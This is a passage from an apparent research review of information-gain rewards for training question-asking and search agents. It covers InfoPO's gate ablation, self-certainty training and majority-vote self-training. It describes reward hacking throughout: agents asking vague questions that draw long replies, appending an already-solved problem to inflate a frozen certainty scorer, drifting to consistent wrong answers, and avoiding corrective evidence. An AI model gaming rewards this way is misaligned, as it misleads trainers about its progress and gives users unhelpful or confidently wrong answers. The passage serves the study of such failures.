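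The method can still give good searches a negative score. In one example, the model could already answer correctly that the Eiffel Tower was completed in 1889. The real documents also mentioned 1887, which lowered the model's confidence, so a sensible query scored −0.24. Liang and colleagues ignore all values between −0.5 and 0.5 for this reason.

Neither method fully prevents an agent from gaining reward by creating doubt and then removing it. Under the rule that multiplies negative values by a tenth, a misleading document that halves the model's confidence lowers the reward by 0.07, and a good one that restores it raises the reward by 0.69. To exploit this, an agent would need to learn to look for the misleading document first, but the method rewards each query only for its own result.

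### Questions that provoke long replies

*InfoPO*, the method of Kong and colleagues, rewards a question according to how much the reply changes what the agent does next. It doesn't compare the agent's belief with a known answer. Suppose the agent asks a customer for a booking number, the customer gives it, and the agent then looks up the booking. The trainer measures the probability of this lookup with the customer's reply in the transcript, and again with the reply replaced by "No information found." The reward for the question is the difference in log-probability.

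In the ideal case, the average reward is the mutual information between the reply and the agent's next action. This shows that the agent used the reply, but not that the reply was true or the action sensible. A reply that misleads the agent into a bad action could earn as much as a useful one.

An agent might exploit this by asking vague questions, such as "Could you tell me more?", that produce long replies and change its next action without revealing anything it needs. Kong and colleagues tested for this by comparing vague questions with targeted ones that ask for specific details, such as an order number. They also tested their method without its *gate*, which reduces the weight on the reward for useful replies when some attempts at a task succeed and others fail, because the difference in outcomes then provides a training signal.

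| | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted questions among the 10% of turns with the highest reward | 58.8% | 32.3% |
| Vague questions among the same turns | 12.4% | 31.2% |
| Average reward for a targeted question | 0.359 | 0.241 |
| Average reward for a vague question | 0.203 | 0.272 |
| Advantage of targeted questions when response lengths are similar | 0.319 | −0.055 |
| Correlation between response length and reward | 0.157 | 0.352 |
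| Average number of turns | 10.4 | 13.5 |
| Average response length | 105 | 141 |

Without the gate, vague questions earned more reward than targeted ones, and conversations grew longer. This is direct evidence that agents can come to favour questions that change their behaviour without helping with the task. The gate largely corrected this, but only because the trainer also had access to the task's outcome.

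Kong and colleagues also removed the reward for success altogether. Without it, the average score of a seven-billion-parameter model across their benchmarks fell from 0.455 to 0.312. A four-billion-parameter model's average fell from 0.481 to 0.319, slightly below the 0.326 it had scored before any training.

### When nobody knows the answer

Apart from *InfoPO*, all of these rewards require a correct answer to score against, so they can't be used for many of the questions people most want help with. Even when a reference answer exists, other answers may be equally good, and Auzina and colleagues warn that rewarding belief in only one may make an agent's answers less varied. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026), which uses gains in confidence to decide which partial searches to continue during training, has the same limitation.

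A trainer without an answer key could reward the agent for becoming more certain of whatever it believes. This would be sound on average for a perfect Bayesian, because the expected fall in entropy is the information gained. But a language model isn't a perfect Bayesian, and it can make itself more certain by writing a confident argument.

Suppose a model is undecided between two answers and then becomes 95% sure of the wrong one. Its entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.29, so a reward for certainty would be 0.71 bits. The logarithmic reward based on the correct answer would be −3.32 bits. Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026) recognise this problem in *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*. Their theory defines information gain as a fall in uncertainty, which they estimate by sampling several answers and grouping those with the same meaning. In training,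 however, they reward only a rise in the probability of the group containing the correct answer.

Rewarding a model for certainty can work for a while. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), Xuandong Zhao, Zhewei Kang and colleagues trained a model to maximise its *self-certainty*, which is higher when the model concentrates its predictions on a few possible next words. On mathematics benchmarks, it did about as well as a model trained with GRPO using correct answers.

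But when a frozen copy of the model did the scoring, the agent learned to end its answer with an extra problem it had already solved, which raised its certainty score while its accuracy collapsed. Scoring with the current version of the model prevented this. Freezing the scorer therefore has opposite effects in the two settings. An agent can learn to exploit a frozen measure of certainty, but adding an irrelevant solved problem wouldn't help with Dou's frozen scorer, because it measures belief in a known answer.

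In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Sheikh Shafayat, Fahim Tajwar and colleagues rewarded a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. At first, this worked nearly as well as training with correct answers, because the majority was often right. With longer training, the reward increasingly favoured answers that were consistent but wrong, and performance collapsed.

A reward for certainty also gives an agent a reason to avoid evidence that might change its beliefs. The Eiffel Tower documents made the model less sure of the right date, so an agent rewarded for certainty would have earned more reward by not reading them. The same applies when the agent's first guess is wrong and the documents would have corrected it, because the agent usually becomes less certain before it settles on the right answer.
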